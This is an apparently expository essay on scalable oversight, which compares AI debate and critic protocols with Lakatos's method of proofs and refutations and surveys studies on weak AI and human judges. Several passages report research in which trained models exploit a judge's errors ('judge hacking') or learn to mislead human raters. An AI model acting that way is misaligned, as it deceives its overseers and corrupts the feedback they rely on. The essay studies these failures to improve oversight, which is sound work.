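# Conjecture and counterexample dialogue as a model for overseeing AI reasoning

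## The problem of checking reasoning that is hard to follow

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though the human judges have limited skill and time. In one family of proposals, one AI system argues for a claim, a second looks for cases in which the claim or the argument fails, and the supervisor rules on the exchange. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that mathematics grows through exchanges of this kind, in which a counterexample often leads to a better claim. It is still an open question whether such exchanges would also let a supervisor check AI reasoning that it could not check alone.

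*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a human supervisor can do with them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. Others a person cannot perform but can judge by watching, such as a robot's backflip. In the hardest tasks, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even after reading the explanation, because any flaw would be too subtle to notice without help. Most readers would have this difficulty with a long proof or a large program.

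### Why a weak judge gives poor verdicts

A supervisor who cannot follow a whole solution can solve the problem independently and compare answers, or judge the solution by how it looks. Researchers have measured failures of both methods. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models grade one another's answers to 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 other questions. Only the researchers knew the correct answers, called the ground truth. The harder the problem, the more often the graders rejected correct solutions. They tended to compare each answer with a solution of their own, which was often wrong on hard problems. In the hard set, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake.

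Judging reasoning by how it reads produces the opposite error. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves, while strong models make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result reads well. As graders became more capable, their accuracy on hard mathematics problems levelled off at around 65%, where guessing gives 50%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and both graders and the systems they grade have improved a great deal since.

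A checker may also notice an error without giving it enough weight. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared AI graders with human experts on students' mathematics. In its case studies, the AI grader was lenient towards solutions that took a plausible course or reached a correct conclusion. In two of the cases, the grader named the student's key error but still gave too high a score.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves a limit on how much evaluators can gain by measuring an AI judge's bias on a few problems with known answers and then correcting for it. When the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no correction method can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half.

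### What training on the verdicts rewards

A bad verdict on a single answer misleads whoever relies on it. Bad verdicts do more damage in training, because the model learns from them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, each answer receives a score (the reward), and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score can come from an AI judge that reads the answer and gives a verdict, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It can also come from a program that compares the final answer with a known correct one, which is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

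Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran both on competition-style mathematics. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems, and the model in training soon overtook it. When the lone judge's verdict was the reward, the reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at about 72.6% and then fell. Training against the answer key reached 77.3%. The judge itself never changed, but it became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones over the run because the model had drifted towards the kinds of wrong answer that this judge accepts. This is judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors.

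The experimenters had an answer key, so they could see the peak and could have stopped there. But the tasks that most need a judge, such as open-ended research or summarizing a very long document, have no answer key. A developer working on those tasks would see only the rising reward.

The evidence about human judges is weaker. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards that imitated human ratings. After training, people accepted the models' wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long stories and 18 on programming tasks, with hardly any gain in correctness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code. They reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward model in the story task never saw the story, and that the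 model in training saw so little of it that in some 86–88% of cases it could not have worked out the answer. When they repaired one of the setups and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Still, the original percentages are probably weak evidence about ordinary training, and the experiment by Kenton and colleagues is better evidence for the mechanism.

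### Proposer, critic and judge

The proposer states a claim or answer and argues for it. The critic looks for flaws in what the proposer says or counterexamples to it. The judge, a human or a weaker model, reads the exchange and gives the verdict.

In the simplest arrangement, the judge sees only the question and the proposer's answer. In consultancy, the proposer also argues for its answer, and in some versions the judge may ask questions, but nobody argues against the proposer. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before the judge. Irving and colleagues had each debater state an answer and then take turns making short statements, with one winner and one loser. Kenton and colleagues use a version in which a proposer gives an answer and a critic responds to it, as do Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

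Differences in design affect how much a comparison between protocols shows. Kenton and colleagues reward the critic when the judge decides against the proposer, while Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer. In consultancy, some experimenters assign the consultant a side, so it has to defend a false answer half the time, and others let it defend the answer it came up with. Consultancy will tend to look worse in the first design for reasons unrelated to the lack of an opponent.

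Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned debaters their sides in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Human judges chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology, and by design about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Guessing would give 50%, so debate moved the judges from somewhat below chance to somewhat above it, a real but modest gain. Results were mixed for AI judges weaker than the debaters.

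Irving and colleagues base their case for using an opponent on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they are explicit that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical matter. Their holiday example shows one complication, which is that objections can also have flaws that someone has to point out. Asked where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading after Alice's objection would choose Alaska, while one who also read Bob's reply would choose Bali.

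### Proofs and counterexamples

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to confirm the result is trivial. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the example of a logical formula with many true-or-false variables. To prove that the formula can be made true, an AI system only has to provide values that make it true, which a weak judge can plug in. Language models show a similar gap between solving and checking. The models that Elasky and colleagues used as debaters solved 60–74% of a set of code and logic problems unaided, and correctly classified 76–91% of proposed answers. Accepting every answer would have scored about 60–74%, so the difference reflects some skill at checking. But these results compare each model's checking with its own solving. In oversight, the judge is weaker than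 the proposer and does not have the proposer's skill at checking.

Counterexamples offer a more specific kind of help. Many claims worth checking are about all cases: a program works on every input, or a theorem holds for every number. In symbols the claim is $\forall x\,P(x)$, "for all x, P(x)". Its denial is $\exists x\,\neg P(x)$, "there is an x with not P(x)". Proving the claim may take a long argument that covers infinitely many cases, and one gap anywhere spoils the argument. To refute it takes a single x, provided that somebody checks that P really does fail there. Suppose a proposer offers this function and claims that it returns the largest number in any non-empty list of integers:

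```
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

A critic answers with the list `[-3, -1]`. The function returns 0, which is not in the list. A judge who could not have written the function, or who read it and saw nothing wrong, can run this input and confirm that the function is wrong without trusting the critic.

A claim that something exists works the other way, since one example proves it but only a general argument can refute it. Many other claims, such as that a research plan is promising, can't be settled by any single case.

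Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe what the critic adds, with a fast algorithm H standing in for the human judge. Alone, the judge can answer a question q only by computing H(q). If a proposer supplies supporting material x, the judge can settle questions of the form $\exists x\,H(q,x)$, such as whether the formula above can be made true. With a critic who replies with y, the form becomes $\exists x\,\forall y\,H(q,x,y)$, and the proposer wins only if it has an x that survives every possible reply. The critic searches through the possible replies, and the judge checks only the one the critic picks. Longer exchanges extend this pattern and, in theory, let a limited judge settle questions whose full argument would be far too long to write out. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes a more cautious form of debate in which the judge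 should rule with confidence only after seeing a fully satisfactory case. He concedes that this form cannot establish the right answer when the simplest argument for it is too complex for any human judge.

The theory assumes a critic that finds a refuting reply whenever there is one. Real critics miss some, so failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove there is none. The function above is wrong only when every number in the list is negative. If a critic tries random lists of ten integers, each as likely to be negative as not, only one list in 1,024 exposes the bug, and a thousand such tests have about a 38% chance of missing it. Finding no fault is therefore evidence only if we know how likely the search was to find one that existed. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes this a condition of its protocol, in which a person questions a single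 AI system. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI system replies, or passing it doesn't count as evidence. Checking one randomly chosen requirement of a conference schedule meets this condition. If there are 200 requirements, a schedule that breaks at least one of them fails the check with probability at least 1/200.

### What makes reasoning more checkable

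An arrangement makes reasoning more checkable if the judge accepts fewer wrong answers, rejects fewer right ones, or has less work to do, and this gain outweighs any loss on the other measures. These aims conflict. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, every extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the AI system may answer badly or the person may make a mistake. If each round goes as it should 98 times in 100, the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives twenty rounds is only $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%.

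For training, Elasky and colleagues consider it worse to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, because the first teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while the second only withholds a reward. Accuracy alone can hide wrongly accepted answers. If a proposer is right 74% of the time, a judge who accepts everything is 74% accurate but catches no errors. Zhou and colleagues therefore report the two error rates separately, and Kenton and colleagues use a correlation score that accounts for all four combinations of right or wrong answers and acceptance or rejection.

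The judge's work is harder to measure. Bowman measured it by length. In experiments where people debated questions about a story that the judge could see only in excerpts, debates were 68% as long as consultancies, and judges of debates were about 10 percentage points more accurate. But length doesn't measure how demanding each step is. Zhang and colleagues work through an example of checking a matrix product, using assumed figures for human effort. Five small random checks met their targets for both kinds of error, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort did not.

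Counting wrong acceptances requires knowing the ground truth. When nobody knows it, an exchange can directly establish at most that a claim is defensible, meaning that it survives every objection the available critics can substantiate to the judge, whether or not it is true. For example, the false claim about `largest` is defensible if the critics try only lists of positive numbers.

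## How counterexamples refine a claim in mathematics

The Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) adapted Karl Popper's view that science grows through bold guesses and attempts to refute them into an account of mathematics. Popper thought that a refuted theory should be abandoned, but Lakatos would often keep a refuted claim and improve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016, revised June 2026) treats this difference as a major departure from Popper.

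*Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) uses a claim about solids as its main example and sets it in an imaginary classroom, where a teacher argues with students named after Greek letters. Three more articles followed, and after Lakatos died, his editors made the series into a book. The footnotes give the real history, and many of the students' speeches paraphrase nineteenth-century mathematicians.

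### Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces and straight edges, such as a cube or a pyramid. Write V for the number of its vertices (corners), E for its edges and F for its faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and a square pyramid has 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed the pattern in 1750. The students guess that it holds for every polyhedron:

$$V - E + F = 2$$

The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in the 1810s. It has three steps:

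1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. Only F has changed, and it has dropped by one, so the claim is true if the flat network has V − E + F = 1. For the cube this is 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals across the faces until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
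3. Take the triangles away one at a time. Either one edge and one face disappear, or two edges, one vertex and one face disappear. The total stays the same in both cases. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the total was 1 all along, and putting back the missing face makes it 2.

Three students each doubt one of the steps, and the teacher admits that he isn't sure of them either. He uses "proof" to mean a thought experiment that breaks a claim into smaller claims, called lemmas. Here the lemmas are that every polyhedron with a face removed can be stretched flat, that every new diagonal makes a new face, and that removing a triangle always follows one of the two patterns. This proof may fail to establish the original claim, but it gives critics three more claims to attack.

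### A counterexample to one step

Gamma attacks the third step. He removes a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube's network. The network loses one face but no edges or vertices, because those also belong to neighbouring triangles. The total falls from 1 to 0, so the third lemma is false.

Gamma's objection does not refute the claim, since a cube still has V − E + F = 2. Lakatos calls it a local counterexample, which refutes a step of the argument but not necessarily the claim. A global counterexample refutes the claim itself. The difference matters to anyone judging an exchange between a proposer and a critic, because Gamma's objection is correct, but a judge who concluded from it that the formula is false would be wrong.

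The teacher repairs the step by removing only triangles on the boundary of the network. Gamma finds a counterexample to this version too. He removes eight of the cube's ten triangles in an order where the eighth takes away two edges but no vertex, leaving two separate triangles. Their total is 6 − 6 + 2 = 2, where it should be 1. The teacher then weakens the lemma to say that some order of removal keeps the total constant until the last triangle. Another student, Kappa, objects that nobody has said how to find such an order or shown that one exists. The first version of the lemma looked obvious, but this one doesn't even look plausible. The teacher is unworried because, in his experience, obvious statements are soon refuted, and complicated ones that have been through criticism are more likely to be true. According to one of Lakatos's footnotes, the first proof that such an order exists appeared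 in 1941.

### Counterexamples to the claim

The students then find solids for which the formula fails.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubic cavity inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra that share an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small stellated dodecahedron | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |

A tetrahedron is a pyramid with four triangular faces. The picture frame is a square frame with mitred corners, so its front and back each have four pieces. The small stellated dodecahedron is a spiky star whose twelve faces are pentagrams (five-pointed stars) that pass through one another. Simon Lhuilier found the hollow cube, which he published in 1812–13, in a friend's mineral collection, where some crystals had another crystal inside them, so not all of these solids were invented to cause trouble.

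Gamma surrenders, saying that one counterexample refutes a claim as well as ten would, so the class should drop the claim and its proof and try something new. He is right that the claim is false as it stands, but surrender discards a formula that is correct for many solids, and the class would never learn what those solids have in common.

### Changing what the words mean

Delta rejects the counterexamples. He calls the hollow cube a monster and says it isn't a polyhedron. He argues that a polyhedron is a surface, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other, each with a total of 2. Saving a claim by redefining its terms so that the counterexample no longer counts is called monster-barring.

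Delta needs four definitions to deal with the table. The two tetrahedra form a single surface, but four faces meet at the edge they share, so he adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. The star passes that test, so he adds that the edges of a polygon may touch only at its vertices, which rules out pentagrams. The picture frame passes both tests, so he requires that through every point in space there be some plane that cuts the solid in a single polygon. The frame fails this test because every plane through a point in its opening cuts it in two separate places.

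Monster-barring does make the terms more precise, and Lakatos grants that the narrower meaning contains a real improvement. But the sentence "all polyhedra have V − E + F = 2" never changes, which hides the improvement. In *Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations*, Downing asks why anyone in Delta's position didn't state the narrower meaning at the start, if that was what the word had always meant. Another student, Alpha, mockingly proposes to end the dispute by defining a polyhedron as anything for which the formula holds. The claim would then be impossible to refute, but it would tell us nothing. Richard Baltzer had proposed roughly this definition in 1860.

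Delta's method would also make a weak judge's task harder. Anyone can count the corners, edges and faces of a picture frame without following Cauchy's proof, but the count refutes the claim only if the frame is a polyhedron, and counting can't settle that. The teacher therefore holds that people have to agree on their terms before a counterexample can be an objective criticism. He avoids the dispute over definitions by asking each time for a counterexample that satisfies every rival definition proposed so far except Alpha's.

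Rho has a different way of keeping the claim, which Lakatos calls monster-adjustment. He accepts that the star is a polyhedron but says the others have counted its faces wrongly. He counts sixty triangles, five for each of the twelve pentagrams the others see, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. The arithmetic is right, but Alpha answers that both readings are legitimate and that one of them refutes the claim. Rho therefore needs a reason to prefer the other reading, and his only reason is that it makes the formula hold. Louis Poinsot seems to have changed his view in the same way. In 1809 he pointed out that the formula fails for such stars, and in 1858 he declared it true of every polyhedron, stars included.

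### Listing exceptions

In the second article, Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, Beta accepts that the counterexamples are polyhedra and that the original claim is false, so he restricts the claim to exclude them, a method called exception-barring. He first claims that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. When the teacher reminds him of the two tetrahedra, he also excludes polyhedra with "multiple structure".

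Unlike Delta, Beta states openly what he has changed. The teacher objects that Beta has no way of knowing when his list of exclusions is complete, because each one answers only the latest counterexample found. The same problem arose in the real history. Lhuilier published a list of exceptions, and the journal's editor, Joseph Gergonne, thought it was complete. Twenty years later, another mathematician noticed that it left out the pair of tetrahedra.

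Beta therefore limits the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes and which he considers safe. This may be too cautious. An L-shaped block isn't convex, but it still gives 12 − 18 + 8 = 2. *Euler's theorem under the microscope* makes the same point about the star, which isn't convex, although its triangles give a total of 2. And however much Beta narrows his claim, he has no guarantee that it is free of exceptions.

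The teacher also objects, more importantly in his view, that Beta chose his safe domain by looking at the solids and never asked where the proof went wrong. Lhuilier's paper had the same gap, since it gave a proof in one part and a list of exceptions in another without connecting them.

### Making the broken step a condition

The teacher starts from the proof. The picture frame refutes the claim, so at least one of the proof's lemmas should fail for it too. He tries the first step, which is to remove a face and stretch the rest flat, and finds that it can't be done with the frame. Alpha explains that this step works only for solids that would inflate into a ball, and the frame would inflate into a ring. So the teacher calls a polyhedron "simple" if it can be stretched flat after losing a face, and he restates the claim as "every simple polyhedron has V − E + F = 2."

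This is lemma-incorporation, in which the proposer finds the proof step that the counterexample breaks and makes it a condition of the claim. Beta needed a separate exclusion for each kind of failure. The teacher found his condition by examining only the frame, but it also excludes the hollow cube, the pair of tetrahedra and the star.

Alpha soon refutes the new claim by putting a small cube in the middle of the top of a larger one. This "crested cube" would inflate into a ball, so it is simple, but its vertices minus edges plus faces come to 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. It also has no cavity, tunnel or multiple structure, so Beta's list does not exclude it either.

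The class goes back to the proof and finds that the second step has broken. The top of the large cube is now a square ring around the base of the small one. A line drawn from the outer edge of the ring to the inner edge doesn't divide the ring into two pieces, so it adds an edge without adding a face. Beta expects the teacher to demand that all faces be triangles, which would exclude even the ordinary cube. The teacher chooses the condition that the proof actually needs, which is that any diagonal divides its face in two. He calls such faces simply connected, and the claim becomes:

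*For every simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply connected, V − E + F = 2.*

Lakatos ranks this method above the others because it uses the failed proof to improve the claim. A counterexample shows that something is wrong, and the proof helps to locate the error. The method also requires the proposer to say exactly which step failed, which Beta could avoid by retreating to convex solids. But Lakatos doesn't dismiss Beta's approach entirely. The teacher has no objection to claiming the formula for convex solids at first, as long as one then checks whether the proof uses convexity. It doesn't, so the restriction can be relaxed.

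One cost of lemma-incorporation is that the claim covers less after each revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a cube with a square hole drilled through it. It isn't simple, so the improved claim leaves it out, but its total is still 2 (16 − 24 + 10). The tunnel and the two ring-shaped faces happen to cancel out. The entry suggests that it would be better to look for a relation between V, E and F that covers all polyhedra. For a surface in one piece with h tunnels and r ring-shaped faces, each with a single hole, the relation is

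$$V - E + F = 2 - 2h + r$$

This formula gives 0 for the picture frame, 3 for the crested cube and 2 for the drilled cube. It also works for the star, which is equivalent to a surface with four tunnels if its faces are taken to be pentagrams, so the formula gives 2 − 8 = −6. Someone who kept insisting that the star's faces are triangles, as Rho did, would have had no reason to look for this formula.

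### Assumptions that nobody had stated

Delta, now a convert, wonders why the teacher doesn't turn all the lemmas into conditions at once. Alpha objects that there is no end to them, since the proof also assumes that triangles have three edges. The students agree to leave out lemmas that are trivially true or follow from ones that are, and Alpha then declares the theorem perfect.

Gamma refutes the claim with a cylinder. If a circle counts as an edge, a cylinder has three faces (top, bottom and side), two edges and no vertices, so its total is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. The cylinder meets both conditions as written. If the bottom is removed, the rest can be stretched flat. Its faces have no diagonals, because a diagonal joins two vertices. The statement that every diagonal divides its face in two therefore has no exceptions, and logicians count it as true.

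The cylinder therefore refutes the claim without refuting any stated lemma. That should be impossible if the proof is valid. If lemmas L₁, …, Lₙ together imply a claim C, then a case where C fails must also be a case where some lemma fails:

$$(L_1 \wedge \dots \wedge L_n \Rightarrow C)\quad\text{means that}\quad(\neg C \Rightarrow \neg L_1 \vee \dots \vee \neg L_n)$$

A global counterexample that isn't also local shows that the stated lemmas don't imply the claim, and that the proof relies on at least one unstated assumption. Here the unstated assumptions are that the flattened network stays connected whichever face you remove (removing the cylinder's side disconnects it), and that diagonals can cut every non-triangular face into triangles.

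Alpha first protests that a cylinder is not a polyhedron, the same move he used to ridicule Delta for making, and then says that everybody had taken the missing assumptions for granted. Gamma agrees on what to add but wants to admit that it is new. He proposes to accept the counterexample, state the assumption it exposes, and add that assumption to the list of lemmas and to the conditions of the claim. The cylinder then no longer refutes the claim, because it fails a stated condition.

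This is what Lakatos calls the method of proofs and refutations. It includes lemma-incorporation but gives up the idea that a careful reading of the proof will reveal every false step. Critics look for counterexamples to the claim, and the proposer uses them to find the weak step. Critics also look for counterexamples to individual steps and check whether these refute the claim too, which is how Alpha found the picture frame. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (Corfield, 2009) quotes the full procedure from Lakatos's book. In its later stages, the mathematician looks for the new condition in the proofs of other theorems, rechecks whatever people had inferred from the old claim, and studies the counterexamples in their own right.

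None of this guarantees that the final claim is true. When Beta asks whether the teacher can achieve perfect rigour, the teacher says he can't either. He claims only that his way of improving a conjecture is better than Beta's.

### Concepts that come from proofs

Lakatos calls concepts such as "simple polyhedron" and "simply connected face" proof-generated because the class needed them to make a proof work. Nobody would have thought of them just by looking at solids. Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, notes that Lakatos never defines the term exactly. She takes it to mean a definition that mathematicians need in order to prove a particular conjecture they consider valuable.

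Lakatos's other main example comes from analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits. In 1821 Cauchy published a proof that if a sequence of continuous functions (functions with no jumps) converges, its limit is continuous too. But the functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x between 0 and 1, are a counterexample. Their values approach 0 at every x below 1 but stay at 1 when x = 1, so the limit jumps. Niels Henrik Abel responded in 1826 much as Beta does, by restricting the theorem to a safe class of functions. In the 1840s Philipp Seidel went back to Cauchy's proof and found the assumption it needed. The largest gap between the functions and their limit has to shrink to zero, not just the gap at each point separately. Mathematicians call this uniform convergence, and with it the theorem is true.

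A critic can also change concepts. When the class first guessed the formula, they were thinking of cubes, prisms and pyramids. Accepting each counterexample means applying the word "polyhedron" to something they hadn't considered, which Lakatos calls concept-stretching. So Delta has a point when he protests that his opponents are widening the concept and he isn't narrowing it. The book version, *Proofs and Refutations* (Lakatos, 1976), reconsiders monster-barring in light of concept-stretching in one section and argues in another that unlimited stretching destroys meaning and truth.

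How much stretching to allow is disputed. The book's editors, John Worrall and Elie Zahar, held that a proof that meets modern standards of rigor is not fallible in any serious sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts this, but only because mathematicians have decided not to stretch the logical terms in their proofs, and a proof that is valid in classical logic may fail in another logic. Even a rigorous proof shows only that the theorem is true if the axioms are.

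### Is this how mathematics grows?

Critics have accused Lakatos of fabricating his historical examples. He described the dialogue as "rationally reconstructed" history, tidied up to show the logic of events. At one point a student makes a historical claim that Lakatos calls false in a footnote, remarking that "actual history is frequently a caricature of its rational reconstructions". Elsewhere a student quotes Galileo, and Lakatos says in a footnote that he couldn't trace the quotation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that pointing out that something should have happened but didn't doesn't falsify history.

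That reply works if Lakatos is recommending a method, but less well if the polyhedra are supposed to be evidence that mathematicians follow it. His own footnotes suggest that they mostly didn't. The students immediately doubt all three steps of the proof, while Cauchy, Poinsot and other excellent mathematicians had no such doubts. For a long time people hushed up the counterexamples or dismissed them as monsters, and decades passed before anyone analysed the proof as the class does.

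Critics also doubt that the pattern covers much of mathematics. Solids are easy to picture, and many mathematicians told Lakatos's editors, Worrall and Zahar, that the method might not work for "real" mathematics. In reply, the two editors added the material on continuous functions to his book and a chapter on Henri Poincaré's algebraic proof of the polyhedron formula. These additions show that the pattern isn't confined to solids, but two or three cases can't show that it is general. Lakatos may not have thought it was. Werndl cites Brendan Larvor, who observes that Lakatos explicitly denied in his doctoral thesis that the account applies to all of mathematics, and the teacher in the dialogue says that proofs mainly improve claims in young, growing theories.

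Corfield still finds the account too narrow. He thinks Lakatos was right to see mathematics as a dialogue but wrong to make proofs and refutations the main way its concepts change. Mathematicians on the blog where he was writing had been debating how best to define a general notion of smooth space, and he thinks describing their discussions as applications of the method would not do them justice. He also asks how the account applies to mathematics before the 1840s, when, according to Lakatos, Seidel discovered the method. And he finds no explanation of how new concepts arise in a theory that already has fixed axioms.

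Werndl tested Lakatos's view of definitions against ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. She examined how mathematicians justify its main definitions of randomness and found only one that was proof-generated. Some definitions capture an idea that is useful for describing the natural world, some are equivalent to a condition that mathematicians already cared about, and others simplify an accepted definition by dropping something redundant. For example, one common definition in measure theory describes a collection of sets that contains the complement of each member and the union and intersection of any sequence of members. The intersection requirement is redundant, because an intersection is the complement of a union of complements, so many textbooks leave it out, though no counterexample prompted the change.

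A single definition can also have more than one justification. The proof-generated definition in Werndl's study, Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, measures how much information a system produces per step, which makes it worth having whatever one hopes to prove. Mathematicians also needed it to show that two systems can share spectral properties without being equivalent. Werndl believes that such variety is normal in nearly all of mathematics. Her detailed evidence comes mainly from one field, but she finds the same variety in two of the subjects Lakatos used as examples.

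Despite her criticism, she agrees with his ranking of the replies to a counterexample. She too considers monster-barring, exception-barring and monster-adjustment worse than going back to the proof, because they leave it unclear whether the claim is true even under the new definition.

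## From Lakatos's dialogue to a protocol for AI systems

Lakatos's students can say whatever they like, and the teacher decides what to make of it. But a protocol for AI systems needs rules about what each party may say and what follows from it. Logicians already had games with such rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* describes a tradition in which two players argue over a thesis, each challenging the other's statements or defending their own, until one wins. The thesis stays the same, so these games leave out the part that interested Lakatos most, the revision of the claim.

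### The classroom as a formal game

*Lakatos-style collaborative mathematics through dialectical, structured and abstract argumentation* (Pease, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) turns Lakatos's method into a game, with the aim of enabling people and software to work on proofs together. The players are the participants in a mathematical discussion, and they make the moves Lakatos described. They put forward apparent counterexamples and answer them with replies such as monster-barring or lemma-incorporation.

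Corneli, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument*, explain how the game tracks the players' commitments. The rules govern whose turn it is, and every move changes a shared record of the discussion. One program reads this record as a set of arguments, some of which conflict. A second program works out which arguments currently stand, roughly those with an answer to every argument against them. These arguments make up the proof or theory the players accept at that point.

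A judge could use such a record to see which objection led to which revision. But the software has only what the players have entered. If nobody had thought of the picture frame, it would have accepted Euler's formula for all polyhedra. Pease and colleagues demonstrated the game on a real mathematical collaboration, which shows that the rules can represent such a discussion, but not that following them leads to better verdicts.

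*Proofs and Refutations, Non-classically and Game Theoretically* (Başkent, 2025) raises a difficulty for any record of this kind. Once Alpha has produced the hollow cube, the class has a proof that every polyhedron has a total of 2 and an example with a total of 4. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that drew every valid conclusion from the record could derive any statement. Başkent concludes that the class must be using a paraconsistent logic, in which contradictions don't have this effect. It may be simpler to treat the record as a list of what people have said, and to count no statement as established while an objection to it is open. But Başkent is right that the players can't always restore consistency by deleting the faulty assumption, since they may not know which one it is.

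In Başkent's account, such a game ends in an equilibrium, where every player is satisfied enough to make no further move. However, players can be satisfied with a false claim.

### What mathematicians do in online proofs

Lakatos tidied up the history in his dialogue, so records of live discussions are a better test of whether mathematicians work this way. Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, studied mini-polymath 3, in which 27 people solved a Mathematical Olympiad problem on a blog in 74 minutes. They sorted the 174 comments by main activity and found that 33% were examples and counterexamples, 20% conjectures, 14% proof strategies and 10% work on concepts. The other 23% were mostly clarifications, cross-references and friendly remarks.

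They also sampled discussions on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. They found explicit examples for or against a conjecture in 34% of the responses, and participants acknowledged and corrected an error in 37% of the discussions. They saw little serious disagreement, but say they have no idea how many errors went unnoticed.

These figures show that examples and corrections are common, but not how often each of Lakatos's moves occurs. Martin and Pease think that with enough ingenuity one could fit most of their cases into his categories. But some cases fit more than one, so a count of each move would depend a good deal on who was counting.

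One episode shows why it helps to fix definitions first. In the Olympiad problem, a line turns about one point of a set until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot. The task is to show that, from some starting position, every point becomes the pivot infinitely often. Because the problem calls this process a windmill, some participants pictured a sail that extends in only one direction. On that reading, an equilateral triangle with a point in its centre seemed to refute the result. Once they understood that the line extends both ways, they no longer had a counterexample. Rho also removed a counterexample by reinterpreting it when he recounted the faces of the star, but he had no independent reason for his reading, whereas the Olympiad problem had specified a line before anybody objected.

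### Prover and skeptic

The people in these discussions were helping one another. An AI critic might instead gain from defeating the proposer, and it isn't obvious how much opposition is useful. In the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account, proof needs both opposition and cooperation. As *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (Aberdein, 2021) summarizes it, a prover presents a proof and a skeptic asks searching but fair questions. The prover repairs the proof where necessary, until mathematicians generally accept it or the exchange shows that it is unsound.

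Both roles are idealizations. A journal referee, a collaborator before publication, or someone who later builds on the result can act as the skeptic. Corneli and colleagues quote Dutilh Novaes's view that the skeptic has to ensure that a proof is "persuasive, perspicuous, and valid". A skeptic who insists on perspicuity, or clarity, could help a weak judge even when the proof contains no error.

According to Aberdein, the assent of other mathematicians is valuable because we assume that they have challenged the proof enough. With AI systems, a developer would need evidence for that assumption. AI debate also differs in who must be convinced. Aberdein classes the exchange between prover and skeptic as a persuasion dialogue, in which each party tries to convince the other. In a debate, according to a table he reproduces from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, the parties try to persuade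 a third party. In AI debate, that third party is a judge who may not understand the subject, and who may therefore be easier to convince of a false proof than a skeptic who does.

*Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (Aberdein and Ashton, 2023) lists the quarrel as a type of mathematical dialogue in which both parties aim to win in the eyes of onlookers. Dialogues can shift from one type to another, sometimes without the participants noticing. If training rewards AI systems for the judge's approval, an exchange that began as a test of a claim could turn into a quarrel, which a system could win by judge hacking.

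### A template for oversight

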